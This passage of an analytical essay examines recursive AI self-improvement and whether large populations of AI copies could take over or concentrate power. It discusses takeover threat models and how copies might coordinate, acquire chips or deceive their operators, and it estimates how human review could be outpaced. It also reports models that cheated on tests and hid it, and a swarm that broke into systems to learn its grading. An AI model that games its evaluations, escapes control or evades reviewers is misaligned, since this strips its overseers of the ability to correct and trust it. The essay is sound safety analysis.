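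**A loop that still includes people.** Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, don't assume full automation. They ask whether today's loop, with human researchers in it, is already strong enough to sustain acceleration if the number of people and chips stays fixed. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The loop accelerates if the product of these three effects is greater than 1:

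- Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so they take the return to research as 1.
- They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an effect of 6.5 in their formula.
- The remaining effect is how much each extra point adds to research effort. It must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

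As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, studies hadn't established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be about 4% per point.

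They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. The margin is thinner than it looks from the two percentages. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and if the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the estimate of past progress. One estimate they cite is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. Another is 2.5-fold, which would raise it to about 18%.

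The table compares the models' main assumptions and results.

| Model | Who does the research? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI alone | *r* between 1 and 4, so the loop probably accelerates |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI alone | *r* of about 1.2, but possibly well below 1 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI and people, in all fields | More than 300 years of progress in a decade, even without the software loop |
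| Chan and colleagues | AI alone | Ten times today's pace after about 17 months |
| Cunningham and colleagues | People with AI's help | About 9% more research effort per point of capability, when the loop needs 15% |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | People and AI, with AI's share growing | Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations |

Cunningham and colleagues describe a stage before full automation, so their result doesn't contradict the forecasts of acceleration after it. Where the models agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors and several of the models use the same few estimates of past software progress.

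### What Anthropic's index measures

Companies can now measure how much of their AI research is done by AI. Anthropic divided its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of this work that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

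This is a very large change in five months, but it doesn't measure how much faster research went. In the table of research effort above, AI that can do 26% of tasks raises total effort only 2.2-fold, even with unlimited copies. With λ = 0.75, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. Even that speedup would require people to move to the other 74% of tasks, and they would still have to supervise Claude's share.

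*Efficiency vs Capability* infers a faster rate of automation from METR's time horizons than Anthropic's index shows. In the paper's baseline, the horizon doubles every 131 days, and each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that remained for people. Over five months, this would cut the human share of the work by about two thirds. In the index, that share fell by about a quarter, from 99% to 74%.

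If we use Anthropic's slower rate in the paper's formula, the capability ratio drops from 3.45 to about 1, the threshold. I wouldn't put much weight on this number, because a company may be slow to hand over work that AI could already do, and five months is a short period to infer a trend from. But it is a reason to doubt that capability is improving as fast as the baseline suggests. Anthropic has published only the combined shares, so nobody outside the company can check the ratings or calculate the ratio properly.

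Other internal figures are even harder to convert into a measure of research progress. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. More code can mean more experiments and better tools, but it can also mean longer programs that do the same job, as Cursor's swarms showed.

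### Can AI choose good experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI's judgement about experiments on eight new research problems, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. This kept programming skill from affecting the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

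Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt was the standard. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time to match a given result. The factor was 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. It refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for every competitor hardly changed its score.

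Since December 2025, the best models' advantage in computing time has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, the estimated probability that improvements in research judgement alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive, and it extrapolates far into the future from less than a year of rapid improvement.

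The models' final results improved much more slowly. Relative to the experts' results, they doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The models got much faster at reaching results that human experts could also reach, but their lead in final quality grew at the same rate as before. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since the same gain in score can be harder to achieve near the limit of what the data allow.

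### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel argued in November 2026 that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI already does well. Naam, in his September essay, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue instead that returns diminish too fast for AI-driven improvements in AI to keep accelerating.

The comparison with mathematics has good support. AI research happens mostly on computers, and many of its goals are easy to score, such as a lower test loss or a faster program. Chan and colleagues point out that agents can make a change, observe the result and learn from it, much as models have improved at mathematics and coding by training on attempts that a computer can check.

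But unlike a proof, a method that works only in large models takes a lot of compute to check. If the necessary experiments grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data that Chan and colleagues cite imply that software alone couldn't sustain an explosion. They think it's unclear whether experiments have to grow this way.

AI's record also varies within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people on optimisation problems when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. They expect AI to help most where checking the results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs.

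This could produce a burst of progress that soon ends. If two processes each use half the computation in training and AI can improve only one of them, then by Amdahl's law the total can at most halve. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. For the loop to continue, AI would have to keep finding new parts of the problem to improve, including parts it currently does badly.

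Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI would run out of improvements that are easy to check. *TasteVal* can't settle this, because its problems were deliberately easy to check and gave quick feedback. The rapid gains in computing time favour Patel's view of such problems, while the slower growth in final results is what we would expect if returns diminish.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider a loop that speeds up progress only in the skills AI research needs. AI could get far better at designing algorithms but improve much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and that it could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier fields lag behind.

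## What could a population of copies do outside research?

Copies that can do research can also write software, trade shares, negotiate contracts and try to change people's minds. Some writers conclude that the number of copies alone could give AI systems, or whoever directs them, more capacity than any company or state.

### Two versions of the argument

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs could overpower humanity by their numbers. Earlier accounts, such as Bostrom's, relied on a system that plans, persuades and invents far better than people. Karnofsky assumes only that an AI can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and asks how many copies its developer could run.

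Karnofsky takes his figures from researcher Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines. Training such a system around 2036 would take about 10^30 FLOP, and running one copy would take about 10^14 FLOP per second. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. If training took a year, the same chips could then run about 300 million copies at once. Karnofsky notes that this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

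The copies could then earn money, use it to rent more chips, and find ways to run on less computation, which might increase their number to billions. Karnofsky compares them to a planet of highly skilled people, about as numerous as we are, who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about that planet.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a more urgent version in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, speaking for himself. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he expects that if progress continues as it has since 2018, the world could have billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. The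 hardware trend makes the number plausible. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 14 million copies, would reach about two billion after four years of growth at 3.4-fold a year. Christiano's argument also depends on these systems being faster and better than people.

Paul Christiano describes a takeover as AI systems "calling the shots" as humans do today, with nobody able to stop them. If companies built AI as fast as they could, he would put the chance of this at about 50%, though he says any such number is a subjective opinion. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

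Both versions need four premises:

- The copies have the same aims, or at least compatible ones.
- They can coordinate reliably.
- They can obtain chips, electricity and money, and eventually physical force.
- People respond too slowly to stop them.

### Would the copies want the same thing?

Karnofsky assumes the first premise for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons to other essays. Christiano's reason is that training rewards models for high scores, and some learn to cheat and then to hide the cheating. The Hugging Face swarm broke into other systems to find out how a test would grade it. He fears that a similar failure with the more capable systems of 2028 could be irreversible. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that he imagines AI taking over one company, spreading across the internet, absorbing other companies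 and recruiting human allies until the process snowballs.

But copies that all try to get high scores don't necessarily share a goal, any more than students trying to get top marks in the same exam do. The contrast between the Hugging Face agents and DeepMind's provers suggests that whether copies help each other or compete may depend on how they are scored.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, thinks the copies would be much more unified. He told Luisa Rodriguez that if up to five companies each run a million copies of up to three models, there are "basically 10 minds" that decide almost everything. This is reasonable for values that come from training, since all copies of a model share them. But instructions can still set copies against each other. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate, each copy will try to get a better price for its own side.

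Copies with rival owners may also spend much of their effort countering each other's work. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an earlier interview with Patel, Christiano expected groups of people to go on competing economically and militarily, with AI systems doing more and more of the work. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between owners won't protect us if the AI systems on every side have goals unlike ours and would rather cooperate with each other. That is true, but it makes the first premise much harder to satisfy, because systems that different companies trained for different purposes would have to prefer each other's success to that of the people they work for.

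People also disagree about whether an incident like July's could grow until nobody could reverse it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds this plausible but suspects that many people don't. He lists ways the growth might stop, for example if the AI gets its reward and has no interest in further control, or if it decides that continuing is too risky.

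### Could they organise, and on whose chips?

Karnofsky says only that there seem to be many ways for copies to coordinate, such as opening email accounts and sending each other messages. Communicating is easier than coordinating well. The Hugging Face agents had a busy message board but still duplicated work and acted on a false belief about their test. A conspiracy across several companies would also have to hide its messages and keep working after losing members to shutdowns and retraining.

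Having many copies would be a bigger advantage in tasks that need little coordination than in research. If λ is 0.6, 300 million copies working on one research problem make progress only about 120,000 times as fast as a single copy. But persuading a million voters takes a million separate conversations, and copies can hold them all at once with very little duplication. Searching many companies' software for security holes can be divided up almost as well.

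Running a million copies of a model about as capable as GPT-5 would take roughly 20,000 Blackwell chips with a medium context, or 240,000 with a long one, based on Epoch AI's figures. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw 40 to 480 megawatts. A site that large would be hard to hide, though its owner could pass it off as an ordinary business.

Karnofsky accepts that if the threat became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places where most servers are. In his scenario, the copies therefore need either human allies who rent property for them or a way to deceive the company that runs them. He thinks running only a few copies would still be dangerous, because one that escaped could rent computing power and multiply.

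His expectations about how much money the copies could make seem too high. He supposes that each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader. But if hundreds of millions of copies offered those skills, the price of their work would fall, possibly to little more than the cost of the chips, and copies with legitimate employers would be competing for the same work. A population of copies could still get rich from inventions it managed to keep for itself, but we can't estimate its income by multiplying today's salaries by the number of copies.

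### Could people keep up?

Christiano doubts that people would act quickly even if they could still switch the systems off. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that an AI system could recruit allies and turn people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut AI down, the public might not know whether the problem was AI, the government or a technology company. BetaKit adds that people would have to agree to give up systems that they rely on and that their rivals might keep.

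The July incident is mixed evidence. The apparent shutdown of most of the agents disrupted the swarm, so switching off a swarm can work when a single company runs all of it. But the disruption came five days after the agents started using the board, and after they had attacked another company.

In ordinary operation, people would have to notice trouble by reviewing what the agents do. Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, says that AI already works at about 10 times human speed, and that an automated researcher working nights and weekends would do roughly 50 times as much per week as a person. (A week has 168 hours, and 168 × 10 ÷ 40 is 42, so 50 is slightly high.) Suppose a company runs a million copies at this pace, and a reviewer can check an hour's worth of human work in five minutes:

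- In a week, the copies do 1,000,000 × 168 × 10 = 1.68 billion hours' worth of human work.
- Checking it at five minutes per hour takes 140 million reviewer hours.
- At 40 hours a week each, the company needs 3.5 million reviewers.

If reviewers instead read the complete records of a random 1% of the copies, the company would need 35,000 reviewers. That sample would be enough to catch widespread misconduct. If 700 copies took part in an attack, as at Hugging Face, it would include at least one of them 99.9% of the time. The chance of including a single copy that did something dangerous would be 1%. Both figures assume the reviewer recognises the problem, which is doubtful when the agents know someone may be checking.

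Reviews also come late. Between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, a copy running at 10 times human speed does 640 hours of work, as much as one person does in 16 weeks. A company can shorten the delay by requiring permission before certain actions, but then the copies spend much of their time waiting and lose part of their speed advantage.

Some work is much easier to check. A computer can verify a formal proof in Lean, although people still have to work out what the result means. Clark defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results, and thinks its early stages have begun. AI could review AI's work when no simple program can check it. Christiano expects this to become necessary for large parts of AI development, and warns that AI systems can obscure what they are doing. Reviewers that are copies of the same model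 may also miss the same things.

### One commander or many users?

A large workforce of AI copies could change who holds power even if every copy does exactly what its owner wants. Rose Hadshar, who researches the concentration of power, suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours thinking of AI systems as equivalent to human workers. A few companies and governments could then become far more capable than everybody else. Rulers and executives have always needed many people to carry out large projects, and those people can strike, resign or refuse. In Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of Hadshar's concern, laws and elections might formally continue but have little effect once the largest projects no longer need people.

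This outcome depends on fewer doubtful premises than Karnofsky's, because the owner gives the copies a common aim, pays for the chips and has no reason to switch them off. But the copies must obey, and some might refuse, as DeepMind's whistleblowers did when others cheated. An owner could try to train them not to refuse.

Rivals with copies of their own are a bigger obstacle. The leading AI companies hold only a minority of the world's AI computing power, so none of them could run most of the world's copies. A group could still gain a large lead if its model were much better than anybody else's, or if a government took control of several companies' chips.

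The capacity could instead spread to many users. An October 2026 paper from RAND, a research institute, argues that a "distributed superintelligence" already exists, made up of millions of models and agents whose collective capabilities no single model has. They don't need to be brilliant, because software is fast, has an enormous memory, and is easy to copy and adapt, which amplifies ordinary intelligence.

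The name is premature by Bostrom's standard for a collective superintelligence, since most of today's agents work on unrelated tasks for unrelated people. The paper is more convincing about governance. Rules for a few leading companies don't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer* that nobody can stop such models from spreading, so safeguards must be built into the chips.

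A population of AI copies could cause harm without planning to and without a single AI in command. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes an essay in which Christiano described AI systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure. In his scenario, companies increase profits by manipulating customers, police forces reduce complaints without making anyone safer, and people gradually lose influence over where society is heading. The blog's author, the economist Robin Hanson, doubts stories in which one AI suddenly gets far ahead of the rest of the world. He argues that innovation has mostly come in small steps in many places, and that sharing has let most of the world gain even from the largest steps. If he is right, a single AI in command is less likely, but his argument gives little reason to doubt the gradual loss of influence, which could happen even if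 everyone had equally good AI.

### Does any of this need an intelligence explosion?

Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that steady progress in AI may matter as much as an intelligence explosion. Models went from failing at simple addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years, and nobody counts that as an explosion. If this pace continues, he expects AI to surpass people in most domains within a fairly small number of years. He adds that a new technology tends to have little effect until it is useful enough to adopt, and then changes an industry quickly, so even smooth progress in AI could cause abrupt changes in the economy.

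Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on an explosion either. Once a model is good enough, its owners can run more copies by adding chips, even if the model never improves.

Smith also thinks that slowing AI down would do little to counter an explosion. Halving the pace of progress might delay an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. But he accepts that if progress is steady, a slower pace could help safety research keep up. In that case, a few extra years could also be enough for the rest of society to train reviewers, pass laws and improve computer security, which would make a large population of copies much less dangerous when it arrived.
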